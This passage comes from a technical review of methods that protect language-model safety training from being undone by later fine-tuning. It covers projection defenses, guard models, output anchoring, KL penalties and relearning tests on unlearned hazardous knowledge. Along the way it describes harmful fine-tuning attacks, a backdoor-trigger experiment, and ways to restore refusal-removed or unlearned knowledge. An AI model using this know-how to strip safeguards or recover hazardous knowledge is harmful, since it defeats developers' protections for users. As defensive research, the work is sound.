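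If safety had its own subspace, alignment training and harmful training should both change it, so their updates should overlap strongly. All pairs of updates overlapped more than random subspaces would, but the overlap between alignment and harmful updates was not the largest in any layer of any model. Useful and harmful updates overlapped more, possibly because useful and harmful training started from the same chat model and used the same settings, while alignment training started from the base model. Even so, the result is evidence against a cleanly separate safety subspace.

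Harmful and harmless prompts also produced internal states that occupied overlapping subspaces. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that a simple classifier can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, because two groups of points can spread along the same directions and still lie on opposite sides of a plane. Other researchers have switched refusal on or off in a model with fixed weights by adding or removing one direction in its internal states. Ponkshe and colleagues accept those results but point out that such a direction may not stay specific to safety once the weights change. Their study covers only linear subspaces.

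*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports greater separation. It compares the leading directions of a safety update with those of the original weight matrix. Their similarity was usually below 0.1 when the safety training used LoRA and generally above 0.4 when it changed all the weights. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random unit vectors have a typical dot product of about 0.016, so the LoRA updates were nearly perpendicular to the model's strongest existing directions. Developers may therefore be able to make safety more separate through their choice of training method. But later training on a useful task can also change the weights along directions that the original model hardly used.

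A subspace defense can protect safety even if its subspace also carries other abilities, but the greater this overlap, the more useful learning the defense blocks. How well it protects safety depends on whether the subspace includes every direction that could remove refusal.

### Protecting general ability during safety training

Projection can also protect a model's general abilities while the developer trains it to be safer. Researchers call the loss of these abilities during safety training the alignment tax. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reduce this loss in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, using the same null-space identity as AlphaEdit. They collect layer inputs from 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, math and programming, and project each safety gradient so that the update barely changes the layer's outputs for those inputs.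 The null space is again approximate, because the method treats eigenvalues up to 0.0005 as zero.

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench measure how often harmful requests succeed, so lower scores in the table are better. Higher scores are better on the other tests, including AlpacaEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions.

| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
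| Llama 3 8B, before | 7.5% | 34.2% | 63.8% | 75.4% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, after | 0.2% | 16.8% | 63.6% | 76.4% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 13.8% | 41.9% | 71.7% | 81.7% | 94.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after | 0.5% | 19.5% | 71.7% | 82.0% | 94.3% |

Both models became much safer with little loss of general ability. The projection seems to have limited that loss, since the same training without it also improved safety but significantly reduced general ability. When Niu and colleagues lowered the cutoff or collected more general examples, the projection preserved general ability better but safety improved less. This tradeoff would not occur if safety and general ability used entirely separate directions.

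*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) protects only two directions at a time. These are the loss gradients on a sample of helpful answers and a sample of truthful ones, each with up to 200 examples. The method recomputes both gradients every few steps and removes them from the safety update. The table shows results for training on safe answers followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. StrongReject and WildChat measure safety, IFEval measures instruction following, and SimpleQA measures accuracy on short factual questions. Higher scores are better on all four.

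| Model | Training | StrongReject | WildChat | IFEval | SimpleQA | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 56.6 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 1.90 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Safety training | 99.9 | 59.4 | 43.3 | 0.28 | 19.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With projection | 94.5 | 45.8 | 57.7 | 3.28 | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 3.33 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Safety training | 95.5 | 65.8 | 51.9 | 0.53 | 34.0% |
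| Qwen2.5 7B | With projection | 97.1 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 3.03 | 42.7% |

The average gain is misleading because SimpleQA has a very large influence on it. The average is the mean percentage change over ten benchmarks, and every SimpleQA score is below 4%, so small differences there become large percentages. For Llama, the difference on SimpleQA adds 15.8 points to the average, more than the whole improvement of 13.2. Over the other nine benchmarks, the average gain is 31.4% without the projection and 28.6% with it. The individual scores are better evidence. The projection restored over half of Llama's lost ability to follow instructions and nearly all of Qwen's, but it also reversed part of Llama's improvement in safety.

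Another experiment shows how quickly protected directions can go out of date. When Qwen trained only on pairs of answers, it scored 3.35% on SimpleQA if the directions were recomputed every five steps, 2.91% if every ten, and 1.50% if never. It scored 1.57% with no projection, so the outdated directions gave no protection on this test. Not every benchmark followed this pattern, and the MMLU score was highest when the directions were never recomputed. Sun and colleagues claim only a local, first-order guarantee for the losses on the samples they chose.

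Success in this direction doesn't imply that projection can protect safety from later training. A developer needs to find only one weight change that makes a model safer without harming its abilities, but protecting that safety means blocking every later change that would remove it.

### Guard models

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, studied guard models, which screen requests before another model acts on them. A guard model has one narrow job, so its safety behavior might depend on fewer directions than a general model's. They fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless Alpaca instructions and tested each on 20 harmful prompts. Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0%, and WildGuard's fell from 35% to 5%.

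The researchers then added a training penalty that discourages changes in 32 directions of the model's internal states, which they chose mainly for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. With this penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the harmful prompts after fine-tuning. The result suggests that a fairly small subspace can be worth protecting, but the method constrains internal states on sample prompts and doesn't project weight changes.

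The evidence is limited. With only 20 prompts, 85% is 17 refusals and 75% is 15. After ordinary fine-tuning, all of Granite Guardian's answers were ambiguous (neither refusing nor complying), and the measured distance between harmful and harmless prompts was exactly zero, so the model may have stopped working. WildGuard's internal states still separated the two kinds of prompt as well as before, but it refused far fewer harmful ones. Preserving this separation is therefore not enough to preserve refusal, as Lee and colleagues also found in chat models.

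### How training can curve into sensitive directions

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning can damage safety even when it starts perpendicular to every sensitive direction. The paper models training as gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size approaches zero, where time t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

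Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss at the original weights θ*, and let H be the Hessian of that loss. Let F be the Fisher matrix for a safety behavior, and let P be the projection onto the subspace spanned by F's d leading eigenvectors. The model satisfies the Alignment Instability Condition if three things are true:

- **Low rank:** the d leading eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the remaining ones add up to at most a small number ε.
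- **Orthogonal start:** ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε, so training initially moves almost perpendicular to the sensitive subspace.
- **Curvature coupling:** ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ, so the curvature of the new task's loss turns the path toward the sensitive subspace.

The weights start with velocity −g. As they move, the gradient changes at the rate −Hg, so their acceleration is Hg. The Taylor expansion of the path is

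θ(t) − θ* = −tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³

Inside the sensitive subspace the first term is close to zero, which leaves the second. If we take ε as zero and ignore the higher terms, the displacement there, weighted by F^½, has length at least ½γt². The KL divergence is half the square of this length, so

KL ≥ ½(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 2⁴ = 16. Springer and colleagues use this to explain why safety can seem stable at first and then fail suddenly.

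A model with two weights, u and v, shows the effect. Both start at zero. The safety output is v, treated as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, so the KL divergence is ½v² and only v is sensitive. Suppose the new task's loss is −u + 0.4uv near the starting point. Its gradient there is (−1, 0), so training raises u and leaves v alone. But once u is positive, lowering v also reduces the loss, and v starts to fall. Here γ is 0.4, and to leading order the values are:

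| Time t | u | v | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.00125 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.8 | 0.32 |

The paper's proof has a gap, however. The KL formula has an error of third order in the distance moved, and that distance grows in proportion to t. The lower bound therefore contains an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. (The main text also multiplies the bound by λ, but the proof gives γ²t⁴, because γ already includes F.)

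The conclusion fails if the safety output in the example is changed from v to v + 0.2u². The Fisher matrix at the starting point is the same, and all three parts of the condition still hold with γ = 0.4. But u is about t and v is about −0.2t², so the two terms cancel, and the KL divergence grows only as t⁸. This contradicts Springer and colleagues' claim that the loss of alignment under their condition is "structurally inevitable".

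An appendix allows the sensitive directions to rotate as the weights move. Its text requires γ to be larger than a constant ρ that measures the rotation, but its inequality requires γ to be more than twice ρ. The error of order t³ remains in that version. Growth with the fourth power of time is therefore possible, but the condition doesn't guarantee it.

### Projecting every step

The theorem describes ordinary training that only starts in a perpendicular direction, whereas a projection defense corrects every step. As with orthogonal gradient descent, the total weight change is a sum of projected steps. If the protected subspace is fixed, P(θ − θ*) therefore stays at zero, however long training lasts and whatever the curvature of the new loss. In the first version of the two-weight example, projection keeps v at exactly zero, so the safety output doesn't change. With a fixed subspace and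 a projection at every step, the path can't bend back into that subspace, contrary to Springer and colleagues' claim that curvature will bend it back unless the projection tracks the changing sensitive subspace. Any loss of safety must then have another cause.

One possible cause is that the sensitive directions rotate. This happened in the earlier orthogonal gradient descent example, where projecting with stored directions gave f(1) = 6(1 − s²) after a move of relative size s. The KL divergence there is ½(6s²)² = 18s⁴, so here too, doubling the move multiplies the damage by 16. But this damage comes from the curvature of the old behavior, not from the new task's loss. Recomputing the directions as the weights move would remove most of the damage, as it did in that example. For a safety subspace, this requires running harmful prompts through the model again during fine-tuning.

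Fine-tuning can also cause damage by moving the weights along unprotected directions with small Fisher eigenvalues. If such a direction has an eigenvalue of 0.001, moving a distance of 10 along it gives a KL divergence of ½ × 0.001 × 10² = 0.05 to leading order. This divergence grows with the square of the distance, and the contributions from many directions can add up. For large moves, higher-order terms also matter.

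The program also has to project the actual weight change, not only the gradient. Many optimizers, such as Adam, rescale each weight's gradient separately, so an update computed from a projected gradient can still change the weights along the protected subspace. For example, the gradient (2, −3) is perpendicular to the protected direction (3, 2), but if the optimizer rescales it to (1, −1), it no longer is.

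Fine-tuning on harmful answers pushes the weights directly toward any unprotected direction that makes the model comply, so a customer with hostile data doesn't need to rely on rotation or small eigenvalues. Lee and colleagues' experiments with frozen layers showed that unprotected directions of this kind can remain even when most of the model is fixed.

### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues tested parts of their theory on Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B. They estimated Fisher matrices from 100 safe answers, after compressing each weight matrix's gradients to 4,096 dimensions with a random projection. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, as the low-rank condition requires. However, a matrix built from 100 gradients has a rank of at most 100, so most of its 4,096 eigenvalues must be zero for any model, and only the sharp drop among the remaining eigenvalues is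 evidence for the condition.

They also defined an overlap score, (Δθ)ᵀF(Δθ), computed in the compressed space. Half of this score is the Fisher estimate of how much fine-tuning changed the model's safe answers. They compared the score with harmfulness, again rated from 1 to 5, after training on seven datasets.

| Training data | Qwen3, all weights | Qwen3, LoRA | Llama 3.2, all weights | Llama 3.2, LoRA |
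|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 math problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca instructions selected to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
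| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When training changed all the weights, the score was clearly higher for the harmful answers and the two kinds of bad advice than for the ordinary datasets. It failed to identify the selected Alpaca instructions as dangerous, even though training on them raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new leading directions that the original Fisher matrix doesn't capture. A developer can compute the score only after fine-tuning, because it requires the weight change.

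The table doesn't support the paper's statement that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful. Llama's harmfulness score was 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogues or math, compared with 1.11 before. The same math problems raised Qwen's score to 3.63, so the effect depends on the model as well as the data.

The experiments did not measure curvature coupling, the part of the condition that is supposed to cause the drift, because calculating it for these models would have taken too much compute. They compared models only after training had finished, so they did not test the predicted growth with the fourth power of time. None of the training runs used a projection, so the experiments can't show how quickly a projection defense would fail.

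## Limiting distance from the original model, or anchoring its outputs

A projection blocks weight changes in some directions but allows changes of any size in the others. Other defenses limit how far a model may move from the original in any direction, measured in its weights or its internal states. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of limit and found that harmful training got around them. They propose instead holding the model's final internal state in place on a few harmful prompts. They consider a company that fine-tunes its own model on data its customers upload.

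### Distance and drift

The tests used Llama 3.1 8B. A moderation model classified Llama's answers to 1,000 unseen harmful requests, and the harmful score is the percentage classified as harmful.

In one test, Lu and colleagues trained the model on 500 harmful examples with a penalty on the distance between its current and original weights. From step 60 to step 600, the harmful score rose from 8 to 73, while the distance fell from 0.90 to 0.88. Training on 500 film reviews without the penalty moved the weights by more than 2. A limit loose enough to allow the film-review training would also allow the harmful model.

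Two models can be equally far from the original and behave quite differently. In the small network, moving 0.9 from (2, 3, 0) in the direction (2, −3, 0) gives f(1) = 5.63, while moving the same distance directly against the gradient gives 2.98. Training can go from one of these points to the other without changing the distance from the original.

The test shows that a distance of 0.9 is too far for this model, not that every distance limit fails. Outputs change continuously with the weights, so a small enough limit preserves them, and certified boxes rely on this. The penalty was also soft, and Lu and colleagues report only one strength. Nothing discouraged the film-review training from moving further, so it might have succeeded within a shorter distance.

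A similar test penalized the average drift in the model's internal states across all layers. From step 120 to step 480, the drift stayed near 35, but the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. Harmless training without the penalty caused more drift.

### Are harmful directions everywhere?

Another test restricted the direction of training. Each weight matrix could change only by

ΔW = BAᵀ

where A is a random vector that stays fixed and B is a vector that training adjusts. For an input x, the layer's output changes by (A · x)B. Lu and colleagues ran eight trials with different random vectors, and the harmful score exceeded 65 in every one. They conclude that harmful directions are "ubiquitous" in weight space.

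With A fixed, training can still adjust all of B, which has 4,096 numbers for a matrix with 4,096 outputs. If the update covers every linear layer, as in the paper's standard setup, the total is about 1.4 million. The eight successes are good evidence that many separate weight changes can produce harmful behavior, and that blocking a short list of directions won't prevent it. But each trial searched a very large space for a harmful change, so the successes don't show that a typical single direction is harmful.

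Earlier work suggests that most small weight changes don't make a model unsafe. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) measured safety while moving models' weights in random directions, and introduced the idea of a safety basin. *AsFT* (2025) defines this as a region around the original weights where the model stays safe after limited moves in random directions. However, a random step can be harmless even when training can find a harmful one nearby.

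Lu and colleagues also report that the updates from different trials were nearly perpendicular, with cosines below 0.01 in absolute value. This adds little, because it follows from choosing A at random. For one matrix, the cosine between two such updates is the cosine between their A vectors times the cosine between their B vectors, and random vectors with many entries are almost always nearly perpendicular. All eight trials could therefore have found the same B, and blocking that one output direction would then have stopped them all.

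The paper's proof is also limited, since it shows only that some small step lowers the harmful loss. The gradient of that loss with respect to B is GA, where G is its gradient with respect to the whole matrix. If G isn't zero, a random A makes GA nonzero with probability 1, so such a step exists. As Lu and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't guarantee that training will reach a harmful model. The same argument applies to any loss, including one for learning French. It explains why harmful training can still start after a few directions are projected away, but it doesn't show that a tight distance limit, or a projection that leaves few directions free, would fail.

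### Anchoring the final hidden state

A language model chooses each token using its final hidden state, h, the vector its last layer outputs. The score of token t is h · w_t, where w_t is a vector for that token. Lu and colleagues keep these token vectors fixed, so however training changes the layers, it can change the next token only by changing h.

Before fine-tuning, the company runs a few harmful prompts, called anchors, through the original model and stores h at the last token of each prompt. Fine-tuning then minimizes

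L = L_task + λ (1/K) Σ ‖h(x) − h_original(x)‖²

where L_task is the ordinary loss on the customer's data and the sum runs over the K anchors. The main experiments used λ = 50 and eight anchors drawn at random from a pool of 24.

The scoring formula implies that if h moves by at most r on an anchor, the difference between the scores of tokens s and t changes by at most r‖w_s − w_t‖. A refusal token therefore stays ahead if its original lead was larger than that, however the layers below changed. But the bound covers only the first token of the answer to that anchor. Later tokens and answers to other prompts depend on hidden states that the penalty doesn't constrain. The penalty is also soft, so it doesn't fix r in advance.

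The main test used four tasks: film-review sentiment, news topics, school mathematics and general instructions. Each training set had 1,000 examples (700 for general instructions), 10% of them harmful, and the model made 20 passes through the whole set. The table gives averages over the four tasks.

| Method | What it constrains | Harmful score | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | Nothing | 70.7 | 78.1 |
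| Vaccine | Sensitivity to internal drift | 62.5 | 73.3 |
| Booster | Learning along harmful gradient directions | 62.3 | 73.7 |
| Lisa | Distance from the original weights | 52.5 | 73.5 |
| DeepAlign | Probabilities of the first few output tokens | 25.1 | 76.0 |
| Anchoring | Final hidden state on eight prompts | 5.68 | 78.2 |

The two methods that act at or near the output did much better than the others, and anchoring did not reduce task performance. On the film-review task, the harmful score was 76.8 with the anchor at layer 2, 55.9 at layer 30 and 5.8 at the last layer. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that when some layers were frozen, training changed the layers above them.

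The protection also held after 50 passes through the data and when harmful examples made up between 5% and 30% of the data. Across that range, Llama's score stayed between 4.1 and 8.2, and the highest score on two other models was 10.3. Even a single anchor reduced the score to about 6.

Lu and colleagues explain this by proposing that the model represents harmful prompts similarly. The final hidden states of 100 unseen harmful requests had an average squared distance of 2.5 from one anchor, compared with 6.8 for 100 harmless texts. But the harmless texts were film reviews, while the anchor and most of the harmful requests were questions, so part of the gap may come from the form of the text. The low harmful scores are better evidence that the protection extends to new requests, although those requests came from the same collection as the harmful training data.

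Lu and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, meaning one designed to defeat the anchors. Their closest test trained the model to give harmful answers to prompts containing a backdoor trigger, and anchoring cut the harmful score on those prompts from 65.7 to 4.7. An attacker who knew the method could target what it leaves unconstrained, such as the later part of an answer. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) describes an attack that embeds harmful content in otherwise harmless examples and an earlier one that adds a safe-sounding opening, but *Safety Anchor* tests neither.

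Like other training penalties, this one works only if the company runs the training itself.

### Matching the old outputs

In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) constrain a network's outputs while it learns a new task. They first record the original network's label probabilities for the old task on each new training image. They then train the network on the new labels while penalizing differences from the recorded probabilities. The method doesn't need any data from the old task.

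In the small network, a penalty on the actual change in f(1) avoids the errors of the Fisher-weighted penalty. It also covers rerouting through c, because it penalizes a change in the output no matter which weight caused it. Preserving f(1) preserves f at every other input, since f(x) is x times f(1). In real networks, preserving the outputs at some inputs doesn't guarantee preserving them at others, so the choice of inputs matters.

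Li and Hoiem point out that a network that kept the original model's outputs on all relevant images would keep its old accuracy exactly, but that images from the new task may poorly represent those from the old one. In the PackNet comparison, their method's error on ImageNet rose by more than ten percentage points.

### RL's Razor

In their experiment with digits and clothing, Shenfeld and colleagues found that output divergence predicted forgetting much better than weight change did. They mainly wanted to explain why reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for good answers among those it generates, causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers from another source. Their explanation, which they call RL's Razor, is that among the many solutions to a new task, RL tends to find one close to the original model in KL divergence.

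The digit task shows why there are many solutions. The network only had to tell even digits from odd ones, so any even label was correct for an even digit. Suppose the original network gives an image of an even digit a probability of 0.6 for "4", 0.2 for "2" and 0.2 for odd labels. Removing the odd labels and rescaling gives 0.75 for "4" and 0.25 for "2", which is perfect on the new task and has a divergence from the original of log(1/0.8) = 0.22. If SFT always uses the label "2", the result is also perfect on the new task, but the divergence is log(1/0.2) = 1.61.

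Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the solution closest to the original model, under certain regularity conditions and if the distributions the model can represent form a convex set. Neural networks don't generally satisfy the convexity condition, so the experimental evidence is more persuasive. On the digit task, SFT on labels calculated to solve the task with the smallest divergence from the original model caused even less forgetting than RL did. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model also matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. The training answers therefore seem to matter more than the algorithm.

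*Retaining by Doing* also attributes RL's advantage to training on the model's own answers. SFT caused little or no forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Forgetting was still severe when the original model generated the answers only once.

### Divergence on old and new tasks

Shenfeld and colleagues measured divergence on the new task, which can be done without old data. But only divergence on the old task has a proved connection to forgetting. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) states that if the old network's probabilities match the true distribution of labels, the increase in cross-entropy loss on the old task equals the KL divergence between the old and new networks. Both are the average of log(p_old/p_new) over labels drawn from p_old.

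Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a bound for models that generate text:

change in old-task reward ≤ B √(HD/2)

Here B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the average divergence per token on old-task prompts, measured along answers written by the old model. The bound holds however the weights changed, so rerouting can't violate it. But D must be very small for the bound to be useful. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and answers can be 1,000 tokens long, D can be at most 0.000005 for the bound to guarantee a loss of at most 0.05. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), most fine-tuning settings stayed within a divergence of 0.3 per token from the base model. With D = 0.3, the bound guarantees nothing for answers of seven tokens or more, because it exceeds 1,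 the largest possible loss.

Divergence on the new task has no such guarantee, and later results on it are mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between this divergence and forgetting on one dataset and often a negative one on another, but each correlation used only six points. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the relationship in its theory.

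Even on old tasks, a large divergence doesn't necessarily mean forgetting, since a model can change its wording and still give correct answers. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) measured divergence on old tasks in RL and SFT versions of one model with 3 billion weights. The RL version diverged more but retained more of its old skills. This is consistent with Luo and colleagues' bound, which limits the possible damage but doesn't predict how much will occur.

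### KL penalties in practice

RL training often subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the KL divergence from the original model, measured on prompts from the current task. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the distribution that maximizes the penalized reward is found by multiplying each correct answer's original probability by e^(1/β), then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. *Retaining by Doing* used β = 0.05, which makes the factor about 485 million. With that penalty, a sole correct answer that the original model gave one time in a million could reach a probability of 99.8%. In the paper's experiments, removing the penalty made little difference to learning or forgetting, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions.

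Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence. The table shows average accuracy for the version with 4 billion weights. GRPO and GSPO are RL algorithms.

| Method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

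RL still caused substantial forgetting. The KL penalty helped somewhat here, but it consistently reduced learning across three model sizes and did not consistently improve final accuracy.

Luo and colleagues' own method constrains the weights. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most and penalizes changes to them during later tasks. Marking the same number of weights at random gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%, so the choice of weights mattered. To justify the method, they start from the bound on old-task divergence, approximate it with Fisher information, and then use weight movement as a rough substitute for the Fisher values. With these approximations, the method no longer guarantees a bound on divergence, but the result shows that a weight constraint can reduce accidental forgetting more than an output penalty measured on the wrong prompts.

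A penalty that keeps a model close to the original also can't protect skills the model learns later. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn and then lose skills within a single RL run. They compared a KL penalty with replay, which keeps training the model on its own earlier correct answers. On mathematics, models with the KL penalty learned less and forgot more than models with replay at the same learning rate. For a model with 8 billion weights, final accuracy on each mathematics problem was on average 17.5 points below its best under RL without a penalty, but only 4.5 points below with replay. On programming, where the original model could already solve most problems within 64 attempts, the KL penalty preserved most of that ability.

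These forgetting experiments did not involve an attacker. An attacker could exploit any prompts that the output constraint doesn't cover. In Lu and colleagues' backdoor test, the undefended model had a harmful score of 3.2 on prompts without the trigger and 65.7 on prompts with it. A company that compared the model's outputs only on prompts without the trigger could easily miss the change.

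## Relearning what a model was trained to forget

A developer may also want a model to lose certain knowledge, for example about dangerous pathogens, and not relearn it during further training. Unlearning trains the model to lose that knowledge using two sets of examples. The forget set covers the knowledge to remove, and the retain set covers what the model should still know.

The developers in the previous section tried to stay close to the original model because it was the safe one. In unlearning, the original model has the unwanted knowledge, so some researchers move the weights as far from it as they can.

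### RMU and NPO

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal states. The developer picks a random vector u and a scale c, then trains the model to reduce

‖h − cu‖²

where h is the internal state at a chosen layer for each token of the forget set. A second term penalizes changes in the internal states on retained text. After training, a question about a dangerous pathogen produces a state that later layers can't use. But the model still has to recognize the subject in order to scramble its state, and the loss doesn't require any change to knowledge stored elsewhere in the network.

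Negative preference optimization (NPO) acts on the outputs. It lowers the probability π(x) of each forget text x relative to the original model's probability π₀(x), by minimizing

−(2/β) log σ(−β log(π(x)/π₀(x)))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a constant. The gradient of this loss is the gradient of log π(x) multiplied by 2σ(β log(π(x)/π₀(x))). This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, it is about 0.24 once log π(x) has fallen by 20. Gradient ascent, an older method that simply raises the loss on the forget set, has no such brake and can ruin the model.

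### Scoring a relearning test

A relearning test measures accuracy on the forgotten subject before unlearning, after it, and after further training. The best reference is a model that never had the knowledge and goes through the same further training. If the unlearned model then scores no higher than this reference, the further training alone can explain its score. If it scores higher, some of the knowledge probably survived unlearning.

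If the data used for further training contain none of the forgotten knowledge, any recovery must come from what the weights still hold. If the data contain part of it, the test questions must cover a different part. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) unlearn the whole forget set, train the model again on 80% of it and test on the other 20%, with the split designed so that the two parts share as little information as possible.

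Many of these tests use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. A model with no hazardous knowledge could therefore score well above 25%, which is another reason to test a reference model.

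### Recovery from ten examples

The most influential early result came from Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They compared RMU and NPO with ordinary training to refuse questions on the same subjects, using Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion weights. They then trained each model on ten examples from the retain set, which by definition doesn't overlap with the forget set. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.4%.

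| Method | After unlearning | After ten retained examples | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

With 1,000 retained examples, all three models recovered fully. Ten examples can't teach the answers to 1,273 questions, so unlearning must have left most of the knowledge in the weights and hidden it, much as refusal training does. Łucki and colleagues also restored RMU's accuracy to 64.7% without changing any weights, by removing certain directions from the model's internal states.

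The study did not compare its results with those of a model that had never seen the material. NPO's 52.7% is weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than RMU's 61.6% because of the longest-answer rule. RMU's result is hard to explain unless the knowledge survived. This matters for accidental recovery as well as attacks, because a customer could easily fine-tune a model on harmless biology.

### Distance from the original weights

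*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) studied the problem in image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch without the forget set, which provided an exact reference. In one experiment, the forget set was 500 unusual pictures of airplanes, because a model can classify typical ones correctly without having trained on them.

The retrained model classified just under half of the unusual airplanes correctly, and its accuracy hardly changed after further training on the retain set alone. Several unlearned models also started near 50% but rose to nearly 100% after the same training, which included no forgotten pictures. This recovery was somewhat weaker when the further training used new pictures instead of retained ones.

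The models that recovered most had moved only a short distance from their original weights. Siddiqui and colleagues also looked for barriers between the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θᵤ by testing models along the straight line

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθᵤ

for α from 0 to 1. A barrier is a stretch of this line where accuracy collapses. They found one between the original and the retrained model, but none for several of the methods that were easy to reverse.

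Siddiqui and colleagues then built three methods around these findings. One rewards distance from the original weights during unlearning. Another adds random noise to every weight and repairs the damage by training on the retain set. Models unlearned with either method resisted relearning much better than those produced by earlier methods. The third method creates a barrier directly, by raising the loss halfway between the two models. It produced a larger barrier than the other two but moved the weights a fairly short distance, and the resulting models resisted relearning less well. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that distance predicts resistance to relearning more reliably than the barrier does.

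The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test pictures. The experiments also don't separate the effect of distance from the effect of destroying information. With enough noise, the second method becomes retraining from a random start, which removes the knowledge because nothing of the old network is left.

The small network f(x) = abx, with a second output h(x) = ax, shows why weight distance alone can't determine whether a model will relearn what it was trained to forget. Suppose the weights start at (a, b) = (2, 3), where f(1) = 6 is the knowledge to remove and h(1) = 2 is the behavior to retain.

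| New weights (a, b) | Distance | f(1) after the move | f(1) after training on h alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 6) | 3.16 | 6 | 12 |

Setting a to 0 hides the knowledge but damages h. Training on h brings a back to 2, and f(1) returns to 6 without any examples of f. Setting b to 0 doesn't affect h, so training on h never changes b and the knowledge stays lost. Here, whether training on h restores the knowledge depends on whether h, the retained behavior, also uses the changed weight. The longest move removes nothing, so a large distance doesn't imply removal, and setting b to 0 shows that removal doesn't require the largest distance.

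### Which weights moved

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) make this argument for language models in *Distance Is Not Enough*. In a linear layer, a weight's gradient is a multiple of its input. If an input is active on forgotten text but zero on retained text, training on retained text can't change the weights attached to it. Changing those weights also doesn't affect the model's behavior on retained text, as in Gradient Projection Memory.

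For each weight W, they compute two importance scores,

forget importance = |W| × (input size on forget text / input size on retained text)

retain importance = |W| × (input size on retained text / input size on forget text)

and compare them with the squared changes that unlearning made. The forget–retain alignment gap is the cosine similarity between the squared changes and forget importance, minus the cosine similarity between the squared changes and retain importance. A high value means that unlearning concentrated on weights that mattered mainly for the forgotten text. The calculation takes seconds or minutes and doesn't require a relearning test.

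They tested the score on TOFU, a dataset of invented facts, so they could train a reference model without the forget set. The table gives averages for Llama 3.2 1B. Extraction strength runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model can complete a forgotten answer from a shorter opening. Further training lasted one pass through the data. Selective pruning and forget–retain pruning both set chosen weights to zero. Chen and colleagues designed forget–retain pruning to give a large alignment gap.

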